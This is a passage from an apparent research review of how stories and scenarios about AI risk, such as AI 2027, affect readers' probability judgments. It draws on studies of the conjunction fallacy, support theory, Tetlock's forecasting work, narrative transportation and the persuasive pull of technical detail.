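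They had better evidence from tennis. Most of the 93 people they asked about Björn Borg, then the Wimbledon champion, thought he was more likely to lose the first set of the 1981 final and win the match than to lose the first set at all. The researchers then showed other people sequences of won and lost sets and asked which descriptions fitted each one. Almost all of them applied "loses the first set" whether or not Borg went on to win the match, so they evidently understood that the phrase covered both cases.

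In the Linda problem, the word "probable" may confuse people more than "and" does. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argued in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that people often take "probable" to mean something like "plausible" or "believable", in which case the feminist bank teller is a sensible answer. Surveys about fiction have the same problem, because a reader who calls an AI story "likely" may mean only that it is coherent.

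Tversky and Kahneman avoided the word in a betting game. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence came up during 20 rolls. People could bet on red-green-red-red-red, or on the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, so it's the worse bet. But it looks more like what a mostly green die would produce, and 65% of the 125 students playing for real money chose it.

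Tversky and Kahneman also considered a more charitable explanation. A speaker who isn't sure of the truth has to trade accuracy against content. "Inflation will be between 6% and 9%" is often a more useful forecast than "between 3% and 12%", although the wider range is safer. People might therefore favour "feminist bank teller" over "bank teller" because it tells them more about Linda. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that this could explain the bets or the numerical estimates, but scenario writers face much the same trade-off. A forecast that says only "something will probably go wrong with AI" has a good chance of being right, but few people will read it because it tells them little.

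### One version or both?

In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins reviews the bad-tempered exchange the two sides published in 1996. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that counting people reduces the error when someone can compare the two statements. They then tested what happens when people can't. They told three groups of Stanford students to suppose that 1,000 women fitted Linda's description. The first group estimated how many were high school teachers, bank tellers, and bank tellers who were active feminists. The second estimated only the teachers and bank tellers, and the third only the teachers and feminist bank tellers.

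Of the students asked about both groups, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule, estimating no more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. But students asked only about feminist bank tellers gave significantly higher estimates than those asked only about bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky interpreted this to mean that people estimate by resemblance in both cases, then correct themselves if they notice that one group contains the other.

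Gigerenzer replied that this didn't violate internal consistency, since no student had given both answers. Kahneman and Tversky thought that was like saying a drug trial can't show which drug works better because no patient took both. Collins sides with them, and their argument is hard to reject. Whether or not anyone made a logical mistake, resemblance explains why the group with the narrower description gave the bigger number.

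Hertwig and Kahneman later tested the question together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), they reported that the effect survived in some frequency versions and vanished in others, depending on details such as the wording of the combination. They interpreted the results in separate comments. Other economists and psychologists found that modest payments for a correct answer reduced the error, as did letting people discuss the problem in small groups.

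The error is therefore easy to produce, but also fairly easy to reduce if people have both statements in front of them and a reason to compare them. Readers absorbed in a novel or a long scenario have neither. The experiments with separate groups are a better guide to how these readers judge likelihood, but they used descriptions only a sentence or two long, so they don't show whether fifty pages of linked events would strengthen the effect or give readers more to object to.

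### Picturing an event

Readers also picture the events in a story, which can change how likely they think those events are even when they learn nothing new. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) that each group then thought the victory it had imagined was more likely than the other group did. Carroll had chosen what each person would imagine, so the exercise gave them no information about the voters and no reason to raise their estimates.

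A common explanation is availability, or judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. To show this, Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel. The median estimate was 13.4. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median was 4.7. The second estimate should have been at least as high, since every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but words ending in "ing" are much easier to think of.

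If events seem more likely when they are easy to imagine, then trying to imagine something difficult should make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*. They told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to picture (low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches), and others read about symptoms that were hard to picture (a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver). Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined the easy ones thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who imagined the hard ones thought they were less likely to.

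So asking people to picture a danger can make them less worried about it if they try and fail. For example, a reader may be unable to work out how a program that controls the internet would go on to build things in the physical world. Becoming less worried can be a mistake too, because the reader may have failed only for lack of knowledge about biology or manufacturing. Detail that makes the step easy to picture would correct this mistake, but it could lead a reader who had no trouble picturing the step to overestimate the danger.

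For example, if Sherman and colleagues' result carries over to long stories, Yudkowsky and Soares's decision to slow down Sable's rise would raise readers' probability estimates more than a faster rise would, regardless of which was more likely to happen.

### Breaking an outcome into parts

A scenario also reminds readers of one way its outcome could happen. Unpacking means breaking an outcome into such specific possibilities, such as an AI catastrophe caused by a cyberattack or one caused by a biological weapon. In *Everybody's an Expert*, a review of a book on political forecasting, Menand describes an experiment in which people were willing to pay more for insurance covering hospitalisation for all accidents and diseases than for insurance covering hospitalisation for any reason, although "any reason" includes all accidents and diseases.

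Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory around results of this kind in *Support Theory* (1994). Their idea was that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is then:

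P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B. Tversky and Koehler proposed that spelling out the parts of A usually increases its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities more prominent.

In one study, one group of people judged that a randomly chosen death had a 58% chance of being from natural causes. Another group judged the parts separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes. Those estimates add up to 73%, although the three categories together cover the same deaths as "natural causes".

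Most catastrophe stories unpack only the routes to catastrophe, and an example with invented numbers shows why that matters. If "AI catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "no catastrophe" has a support of 8, a reader will judge the chance of a catastrophe to be 20%. If a story then describes several routes to catastrophe in detail and doubles that support to 4, the judged chance rises to 33%. If the reader then spent as long on the ways things might turn out fine (regulation, technical fixes, disappointing progress), the support for "no catastrophe" might also double, to 16, and the estimate would return to 20%.

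Unpacking doesn't always raise estimates. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that replacing "disease" as a cause of death with typical diseases "or any other disease" made no difference to people's estimates. When they instead named less typical causes, such as pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, followed by "or any other disease", estimates fell. People seem to have judged the whole category by the examples named, and given too little thought to the heart disease and cancer included in "any other disease".

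A story about a peculiar route to disaster may also mislead readers, by making disaster in general seem less likely. Someone who would have given an AI catastrophe a 10% chance might read a story in which everything depends on a chatbot taking on the character of a paperclip-maker, and lower their estimate to 5% because they are judging all AI catastrophes by an unusual one. Nobody seems to have a simple rule for predicting whether an example will raise or lower the estimate, but whether readers find it typical is a reasonable first thing to check.

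### Experts and the future of Canada

Everyone in these experiments spent minutes on the task. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, gave experts a longer exercise as part of a project that ran for nearly 20 years and led to his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, describes the project's main method. Experts, typically with a doctorate and an average of 12 years' experience, divided their confidence among three possible outcomes to a political or economic question. Their forecasts were barely more accurate than giving each outcome a one-third chance.

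Tetlock found one trait that separated better forecasters from worse ones. "Hedgehogs" know one big idea and apply it everywhere, while "foxes" combine many smaller ideas and are quicker to see the case for other outcomes. Foxes were more accurate, and when events surprised them, they changed their beliefs by about 59% as much as they should have, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

Tetlock then tested a technique that scenario consultants sell to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Clients imagine a wider range of futures than usual and write a full story about what would lead to each. Tetlock had experts do this for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. According to Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, an essay about that chapter, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, every outcome seemed more likely to them, and the average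 expert's probabilities for Canada's futures added up to 158%.

Tetlock describes an expert who starts with the abstract idea that Canada might fall apart, then moves on to particular cases: Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces cling to Ontario, and Alberta flirts with the United States. The stories are vivid and plausible, and the expert finds it "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

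In the flood and Poland studies, the higher figure might have corrected one that was too low. The Canada result removes much of that doubt, because only one of the possible futures could come true, so the probabilities had to total 100%. Some of them may well have been too low before the exercise, but the exercise still pushed the total 58 points above 100%. If an expert with a total of 158% gave one future 40%, scaling all the probabilities down to total 100% would make it about 25%.

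The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence than the 158% total, which would have been wrong however history turned out. Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty failed by about one percentage point, and if a few more people had voted yes, some of the same experts might have looked far-sighted.

Foxes who specialised in the subject were affected most, according to Bet On It. Hedgehogs scoffed at the odd scenarios and kept their estimates under control. A specialist can presumably fill in a bare storyline with real names and mechanisms, and an open-minded one is willing to take the result seriously. But hedgehogs resisted without weighing the evidence, and would presumably have dismissed a good scenario as readily as a bad one. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, a 2001 study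 of historical reasoning, Tetlock and Lebow found that experts with strong theoretical commitments were also more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way.

If this carries over to AI, the readers most likely to overshoot may be researchers and forecasters who take pride in considering strange possibilities. A new story should move them less than it moves a newcomer, but Tetlock's exercise suggests it could easily move them more. However, his experts wrote the stories themselves, which takes more effort and imagination than reading them.

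### When does unpacking help?

People do overlook possibilities, and a fuller list can make their estimates more accurate. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with a branch for "all other problems". When the diagram left out several major causes, people should have moved all the probability of those causes into the "other" branch, but they moved far too little. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

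A story can do the same for readers who had dismissed an outcome only because they couldn't think of a route to it. It's less clear that readers who already allowed for unknown routes should change their estimate. Suppose they put the chance of an AI takeover at 10%, with 6% for routes they can name and 4% for routes they can't. A story then convinces them that a route they hadn't thought of has a 3% chance. If it's one of the routes they were already allowing for, they should take the 3% out of the 4% and stay at 10%, because going up to 13% would count that route twice.

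## How does absorption in a story change beliefs, and by how much?

Readers of a long story judge how well its events fit together, but they may also become so absorbed that they don't notice someone coming into the room. In 1993 the psychologist Richard Gerrig compared such a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses touch with parts of the world they left, and comes back somewhat changed.

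In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) made absorption in a story measurable, calling it transportation after Gerrig's metaphor. They expected absorbed readers to be less aware of facts that contradict the story, and so more likely to accept what it implies.

Their questionnaire has 15 statements, each rated from 1 to 7. Some are about attention ("I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it"), and others are about emotion or wanting to know the ending. Four are about how vividly the reader pictured particular characters or places. Agreeing with "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative" lowers the score.

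### The first experiments

Green and Brock's main story, "Murder at the Mall", came from a true account in Sherwin Nuland's *How We Die*. A student takes her little sister to a mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs the child to death. The story doesn't argue for any view about crime or psychiatric care. Afterwards, readers answered questions about both, including how often a fatal stabbing was likely at an Ohio mall. The eight possible answers ranged from once every 50 years to once a week.

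In the first experiment, with 97 students, the researchers compared the more absorbed half of the readers with the less absorbed half. The more absorbed readers thought violence was more common. They were also keener to restrict psychiatric patients, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In a larger version with 274 students, the more absorbed half again gave higher estimates of violence, and also saw the world as less just. Across three experiments, the gap on the violence questions was about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how spread out people's answers are, and psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 SD small.)

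The mall question is close to a question about probability, so it is especially relevant to forecasts. A single murder, real or invented, is almost no evidence of how often such murders happen, so a reader who raised their estimate much because of the story would have overreacted. But everyone in these three experiments read the story, so the results show that absorbed readers gave different answers from other readers, but not whether the story changed anyone's mind.

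A fourth experiment, with 258 students, dealt with this by adding people who read an unrelated story or no story. The main story was about a starving boy and his dog, stranded on an iceberg, who resist killing each other for food until a plane rescues them. Some students read it normally. Others had to look for words too hard for a typical nine- or ten-year-old, which made them less absorbed.

The students then rated their agreement with statements about loyalty and friendship on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.50 for those who hadn't read the story, 4.65 for those who read it while looking for hard words, and 4.86 for those who read it normally, so the distraction removed more than half of the story's effect.

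This is Green and Brock's best evidence that absorption itself changes beliefs, but the word search may also have made students take in less of the story. Students who did it got slightly more factual questions about the story wrong, and when the researchers adjusted for those scores, the difference in beliefs was no longer significant. It remained significant when they adjusted instead for how many parts of the story students mentioned in their written thoughts. Many of the belief statements were about values, such as whether people should lay down their lives for their best friend, rather than about what is likely to happen.

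### Why might absorbed readers be easier to persuade?

Absorbed readers may be more persuaded because they counterargue less, meaning they raise fewer objections in their minds as they read. Researchers usually measure counterarguing by asking people to list their thoughts and counting the objections. That didn't work for "Murder at the Mall", because students wrote reactions like "Horrifying". So in their second experiment, Green and Brock asked 69 students to go back through the story and circle anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about four passages on average, compared with 10.5 for the less absorbed half. Students who generally enjoy thinking hard circled no more than those who don't.

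Later studies found the same tendency. *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) pooled results from 76 articles and found a correlation of −0.20 between transportation and critical thoughts. The correlation is weak, and the causation could run the other way, since spotting a mistake can pull a reader out of a story. Green and Brock's circling experiment also had too few students to test whether noticing fewer mistakes explained the difference in beliefs.

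People also tend to resist persuasion when they notice it, and a story can make it less obvious. This may help realistic AI fiction less than most stories, because its writers often say what they want readers to take from it. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, put their story in the middle of a book-length argument. But stories designed to persuade don't seem to be less effective. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) found almost identical average effects for dramas made to change people's minds or behaviour (0.23 SD) and those made mainly to entertain (0.24 SD), although the audiences may not have known which kind they were watching.

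Vivid imagery may also make a story feel like something the reader has lived through. In the first three experiments, many students who had read the murder as fiction later said that it had really happened. Green and Brock thought the vivid images might have resembled memories of real events. Yet only the full transportation scale reliably predicted readers' beliefs, not the imagery questions alone.

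Absorbed people may also stay more aware of the real world than Gerrig's metaphor suggests. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) describes a study that tracked people's attention during a story and found that those who were more absorbed also thought more about themselves and the real world. Stories often remind people of experiences that fit the plot, and those memories can reinforce the story's message. Someone reading about a deceptive AI might remember a chatbot that misled them and be persuaded partly by that memory.

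Readers may also adopt the views of characters they care about. In all three experiments with the murder story, the more absorbed students thought better of Katie. But Green and Brock found that liking the characters explained the differences in belief only for the statement that crime doesn't pay. Green and Appel cite later studies in which identification (temporarily taking on a character's perspective and goals) helped change attitudes. This influence is probably less important for *AI 2027*, which follows a company and its models more closely than any one person.

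### Does it matter whether readers think the story is true?

Green and Brock told some students that the account of the murder came from a newspaper and others that it was a short story from a fiction magazine. In one experiment, they told a third group that it was a doctor's dream, reported at a conference on dreams. The label made no significant difference to how absorbed the students were or to what they believed afterwards.

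About a third of the students in the first and third experiments misidentified or didn't know whether the story was true, even though the label was in bold type. Among those who identified it correctly, the results were inconsistent. In the first experiment, people who thought the murder was fiction gave higher estimates of violence than people who thought it was real. In the second, people who thought it was real were more in favor of restricting psychiatric patients.

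For the iceberg story, the researchers made students circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before reading and then told them the right answer. Nearly everyone remembered the label this time, but it still had no effect on their beliefs.

A true account of one murder is hardly better evidence about the murder rate than an invented one, so Green and Brock's readers had little reason to treat the two differently on that question. A fact or fiction label should matter much more for a scene like the apparent sabotage of safety research in *AI 2027*, which would be important evidence if it had happened. Green and Brock's results don't show whether readers would treat real and invented accounts of such an event differently, so they don't establish that people can't tell a story from evidence.

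A study by Strange and Leung, which Green and Appel describe, is more worrying. The researchers told some readers that a story about a student dropping out of high school was not a typical case, but the story still influenced those readers' beliefs about why students drop out.

Work by Gerrig and Deborah Prentice suggests that people pick up general claims from stories, even false ones such as "mental illness is contagious", more readily than details tied to the story's own world. Readers of *AI 2027*, for example, are unlikely to believe that OpenBrain exists, but they may form a view about how fast AI can improve itself.

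Labeling a story as fact can also make people read it more critically. Green and Appel report that when researchers varied the quality of the arguments within a story, at least those readers who don't especially enjoy hard thinking examined the arguments more critically when the story was labeled fact than when it was labeled fiction. If the same applies to AI scenarios, presenting one as a forecast could invite more objections than presenting it as a short story.

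### How large is the effect?

Researchers have often combined studies of narrative persuasion in meta-analyses to estimate an average effect. *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (Sun, Li and Wang, 2025) examined 17 such meta-analyses published between 1997 and 2023. A more recent analysis by Rahmani and colleagues pooled 77 experimental comparisons involving 24,380 people.

In 63 of those comparisons, some people watched or listened to a story while others got an unrelated message or none. The stories moved beliefs towards their message by an average of 0.32 SD, which would make the average person in the story group more convinced than about 62% of the comparison group. The effects on attitudes (0.28 SD) and intentions (0.30 SD) were similar.

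Rahmani and colleagues may have overestimated these effects slightly. When neither the theory nor the original researchers predicted which way a story would move people, they recorded the size of the effect and ignored its direction. A chance movement away from the message would then count as persuasion. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor striking results, doesn't appear to have affected their estimates much, since small studies didn't report larger effects than big ones.

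The average effect across all outcomes was also larger in laboratory experiments (0.32 SD) than in field experiments (0.11 SD), where people usually encountered the story in more ordinary circumstances. The field estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. People who read *AI 2027* at home differ from both groups because they chose the story themselves but may be distracted by their phones.

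The effects can last. Outcomes measured more than a day later showed an average effect of 0.20 SD, compared with 0.27 SD for those measured immediately, but the two averages come mostly from different studies. When researchers followed the same people over time, the effect nearly always shrank, though it was sometimes still detectable after more than a year.

None of these figures measures overshoot. Many of the dramas were meant to teach true things, for instance about vaccination, and viewers who learned from them had good reason to change their beliefs. A comparison with people who received no message also combines the effect of a story's information with the effect of telling it as a story.

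### Do stories persuade better than plain information?

To separate the two, researchers can give one group a story and another group similar information in a non-narrative form such as a leaflet or factual video. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 comparisons of this kind. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled another set of 14 studies that measured effects both immediately and later. In the table, a positive number means the story was more persuasive. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how large or small the true average could be.

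| Analysis | Compared with | Attitudes (SD) | Beliefs (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahmani and colleagues | No message or an unrelated one | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.40) | 0.32 (0.08 to 0.55) |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Non-narrative message | 0.44 (−0.54 to 1.43) | 0.01 (−0.32 to 0.34) |
| Oschatz and Marker, immediately | Non-narrative message | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.30) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.17) |
| Oschatz and Marker, later | Non-narrative message | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) | 0.11 (−0.11 to 0.34) |

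Both analyses found that stories had almost no immediate advantage in changing beliefs. Rahmani and colleagues' estimate is too imprecise to mean much by itself, because its range includes an advantage as large as a story's whole effect compared with no message. Oschatz and Marker's immediate estimate is based on only five studies but is more precise, and it makes an advantage above about 0.17 SD unlikely.

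Stories had a small advantage for attitudes and intentions in Oschatz and Marker's analysis. The advantage remained at follow-ups averaging two months later and had not changed significantly. That counts against a "sleeper effect", in which a story becomes more persuasive over time. All but two of the studies were about health, so the advantage may not carry over to technology forecasts.

*A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence* (Xu, 2022) covers a narrower question with far more data. Across 65 comparisons and 13,113 people, stories and statistics were about equally persuasive. The correlation of 0.016 in favour of stories is equivalent to about 0.03 SD, and the top of its range is about 0.09 SD. Stories were more persuasive than statistics in health messages that encouraged prevention, which may partly explain why Oschatz and Marker's mostly medical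 studies favoured stories.

The experiments on motives and causes compared an event that had an explanation with the same event stated without one. They seemed to show that a little narrative can make an event look much more likely, but they did not compare stories with essays. A good essay also explains causes and mechanisms, so it may make an outcome seem more likely for the same reason.

### Why the difference between beliefs and attitudes matters

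"AI will probably escape human control by 2035" is a belief, which can be expressed as a probability. "Companies should develop AI more slowly" is an attitude, and planning to write to a politician about it is an intention. If stories have an advantage over essays only for attitudes and intentions, their strength may be in making people care about a danger or want to act on it. A researcher who combined all three measures into one score could find that a story was more persuasive than an essay, even if both had the same effect on readers' forecasts.

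In van Laer and colleagues' analysis, absorption in a story, or "transportation", correlated less strongly with beliefs (0.26) than with attitudes (0.44) or emotional responses (0.57).

Even if stories and essays have the same effect on beliefs, both could still move readers further than the information justifies. As an invented example, suppose readers initially put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An effect of 0.32 SD would raise the average to about 21%. If an essay containing the same information also raised it to 21%, the story format would have made no difference. But if the information justified only 18%, both groups of readers would have overshot by three points. To detect this, researchers would need to work out what estimate the information justified, as well as compare the two groups.

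Rahmani and colleagues searched for studies up to 2020 and included only film, television, radio and podcasts, so their results apply more directly to AI in Context's video about Sable than to the book it came from. Six of Oschatz and Marker's 14 studies used printed stories. Across all outcomes, printed stories had an immediate advantage of 0.23 SD over non-narrative messages, compared with 0.08 SD for audio and video. The difference wasn't significant, but it gives no reason to think written stories are less persuasive.

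Stories may also reach more people than reports do, an advantage these experiments can't measure because participants had to watch, listen to or read whatever they were given. Outside an experiment, many of them would never open a technical report on AI. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be attracting a large and varied audience. A story that persuades each reader no better than a report could then change many more minds because more people finish it.

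### Who becomes absorbed?

Most studies of transportation measure how absorbed people happened to be in a story and compare that with what they believe afterwards. But people who already agree with a story may find it more absorbing. Van Laer and colleagues cite a study in which people who had agreed to donate their organs became more absorbed in storylines about organ donation than people who hadn't. In a survey taken afterwards, the most absorbed viewers would also be the most in favour of donation, even if the programme had changed nobody's mind.

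Green and Appel describe an advertisement about winning the lottery that absorbed people more if they believed in their own good luck, at least when they weren't distracted. In Green's *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man attending a reunion at his college fraternity. Those who had gay friends or relatives, or who knew about fraternity life, found the story more absorbing. Experts and people who already worry about AI may likewise become most absorbed in a realistic story about it. If so, their high estimates of the danger afterwards would partly reflect what they thought before.

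To address this problem, Green and Brock ran an extra study with 50 students, measuring their beliefs five to nine weeks before giving them the murder story. Earlier beliefs didn't significantly predict how absorbed the students became, and the more absorbed students changed their views more on psychiatric patients and on whether the world is just. This is better evidence than a single survey, but 50 people are too few to rule out the problem. In a group that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, and van Laer and colleagues' average correlation between transportation and beliefs was 0.26. A correlation of that size between earlier beliefs and absorption could have gone undetected.

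The questionnaires cause difficulties too. Two of the 15 statements on Green and Brock's scale are that the events in the story "are relevant to my everyday life" and "have changed my life". Someone whom the story had just persuaded that shopping malls are dangerous might well agree with the first, so being persuaded would raise their absorption score. Van Laer and colleagues also found much stronger effects in studies using other scales (a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.34 for Green and Brock's). They suspected that most of these studies had put people in a good mood by first asking positively worded questions about their feelings.

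Randomly assigning people to be more or less absorbed would avoid much of this, but researchers have mainly managed to make people less absorbed, by giving them numbers to count or shuffling the parts of the story. Asking people to immerse themselves doesn't increase absorption; students whom Green and Brock told to read like an actor preparing to play Katie's sister were no more absorbed than anyone else. Most of these experiments therefore compare normal reading with disrupted reading, and provide little evidence about what happens when a story is unusually gripping. Showing people a favourable review beforehand does increase absorption, but it might also make them trust the author more.

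Oschatz and Marker tried to estimate how much of stories' persuasive advantage over non-narrative messages came from transportation, or absorption in the story. Stories absorbed people more, but this accounted for an effect of only 0.01, compared with 0.13 for everything else about them. The estimate used seven studies and had little statistical power. It also relied on people's own reports of how absorbed they were, so it could be too high or too low.

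## Does technical detail itself make a story more convincing?

Technical detail could persuade readers without absorbing them in a story. Someone who reads about the 50,000-petaflop-day reporting limit in Branwen's story may conclude that the author knows the subject, and then trust the parts that have nothing to do with computing. Psychologists have studied this kind of inference mainly with mock trials and short scientific explanations, where they can add a detail without changing anything else.

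### Milk Duds in court

In *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Brad Bell describes an experiment he published with the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus in 1989. Students read a summary of a criminal trial in which two eyewitnesses disagreed about whether the defendant was the culprit. In some versions, the defence witness recalled that the culprit had dropped "a few store items". In others, the witness recalled a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi. Among students who also read that the prosecution witness admitted she couldn't remember the items, 47% voted to convict when the defence witness was vague, compared with 6% when the witness named the sweets and the drink.

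A box of Milk Duds has no bearing on who committed the crime. The students seem to have treated the detail as a sign of a good memory, because they also thought the detailed witness remembered the culprit's face better. But Bell cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which people who identified the right culprit remembered peripheral details less well.

The effect depended on the prosecution witness's admission. When nobody asked her about the items, naming them made no significant difference to the verdicts. *Effects of Detail in Eyewitness Testimony on Decisions by Mock Jurors* (Heath, Grannemann and colleagues, 1997) found something similar with 283 students and a convenience-store robbery. Detail improved a witness's ratings when the opposing witness gave none, whether or not the items were typical purchases at such a shop. But Bell also reports four later studies in which minor details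 had no significant effect on how honest people seemed.

Readers of AI scenarios often see one side say that a company will have computing power equivalent to 2.5 million H100s, and the other reply that nobody can predict this sort of thing. The reply may well be right, but like testimony from a witness who couldn't remember, it sounds less convincing because it lacks detail.

### Irrelevant neuroscience and mathematics

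Chip counts look more scientific than a can of Diet Pepsi, so experiments on scientific language are a closer match. The best known is a 2008 Yale study by Deena Weisberg and colleagues. According to Scientific American's *People Love the Brain for the Wrong Reasons*, people read explanations of psychological findings, such as how children learn new words. Some also mentioned a brain region, which added nothing to the explanation.

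People with no training in neuroscience rated explanations on a scale from −3 to +3. Bad explanations, which only restated the finding, averaged −0.73 when they didn't mention a brain region and 0.16 when they did. Mentioning one barely raised these readers' ratings of good explanations, and it didn't lead neuroscientists to rate the bad ones higher.

The added neuroscience had also made the explanations longer, so people might have preferred them for their length. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) tested the effects of length and neuroscience separately with 322 people. Longer explanations and explanations with irrelevant neuroscience were both more satisfying, and the two effects were independent. In a second study, 255 people compared good and bad explanations directly. They usually picked the good one, except when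 only the bad one mentioned the brain.

Other researchers got weaker results or none. *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) reviewed the literature, covering 60 experiments, and found a small average effect that varied a lot between studies. The effect was stronger when people could compare the same material with and without neuroscience, and for text than for brain images. An earlier review, *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, found little support for the popular idea that brain images are unusually persuasive.

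Bennett and McLaughlin also found a larger effect on how satisfying an explanation seemed than on how convincing it was or on jury verdicts. That is a reason for caution about AI stories, because a reader can enjoy a footnote about data centres without coming to believe that the ending is more likely.

The added science may sometimes be relevant. Writing for the British Psychological Society, Christian Jarrett pointed out that in one study, the neuroscience added to popular articles about education came from real research and supported the articles' claims, so readers had some reason to be impressed. The same is true of much of the detail in *AI 2027*.

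Mathematics can have a similar effect. In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the abstracts of two real papers. He had added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts. On average, people thought the abstract with the equation described better research. Those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology didn't share the preference.

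So people who know a field seem better at ignoring empty jargon from it, but they may still be persuaded by a good story they come up with themselves. Tetlock's specialists were the ones most affected by writing scenarios about Canada, and they were filling in the stories themselves.

### Jargon can also put readers off

Hillary Shulman and colleagues gave 650 people short passages about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting, with or without jargon. They reported in 2020 that jargon made the passages harder to read and left people feeling less interested in science and less able to understand it, even when the terms were defined.

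The same group had reported a year earlier that jargon made people resist the message more, see the technologies as riskier and support them less. Jargon in a story about dangerous AI might therefore have opposing effects, making readers argue with the author but also making the technology seem more frightening.

Where a writer puts the jargon probably matters. *AI 2027* keeps many of its figures in footnotes, expandable boxes and a panel beside the text, so readers can see the figures exist without having to work through them. Branwen put much of the jargon in his sentences. If the research on jargon applies here, *AI 2027*'s arrangement should suit readers outside the field better, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

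### What makes a story seem realistic?

Perceived realism, a reader's judgment that a story is true to life, combines several judgments, and a story can do well on some but not others. Plausibility is whether the events could happen. Consistency is whether they fit together without contradiction, and factuality is whether the story seems to describe something that really happened. A 2014 study by Hyunyi Cho and colleagues distinguished these three dimensions, along with how typical the events are and how lifelike the story looks and sounds. *AI 2027* was written to be a plausible and consistent account of events that were nearly all still in the future when it came out.

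People become more absorbed in stories that seem realistic. Van Laer and colleagues found this across many studies, and Green found it among the students who read about the fraternity reunion. But absorbed readers notice fewer mistakes, so absorption could also make a story seem more realistic. The evidence that realism changes beliefs is weaker. In Green and Brock's experiments, labelling a story as fact or fiction made no difference, which suggests that factuality matters less than one might expect.

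Rick Busselle and Helena Bilandzic argued in 2008 that people take a story's realism for granted until something seems wrong. If so, a correct chip count would rarely make a story more believable, but a wrong one could spoil it for a reader who knew better. Accuracy would then matter most for expert readers, while plausible invention would be enough for everyone else.

Some of these dimensions are also much stronger evidence than others. If the events in a story really happened, that is a reason to believe they can happen. But a competent author can easily make a story consistent, and a reader who finds a story plausible may only be reporting what they already believed.

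### Stories with the reader in them

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2026) tested details fitted to each reader's own life. They built a system that asks a person about their circumstances and uses the answers to begin a story about them. The person then continues the story for six or seven minutes, accepting or ignoring short continuations the system offers.

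One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding. Participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. In the other, with 894 people, participants wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert-written story on the same issue, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

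The researchers measured psychological closeness (how close a risk feels to one's own life) and support for policies to deal with the risk. The table shows how much higher the As-If Machine group scored, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Experiment | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Closeness | Satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 |
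| Policy attitudes | Science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Policy attitudes | Satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 |

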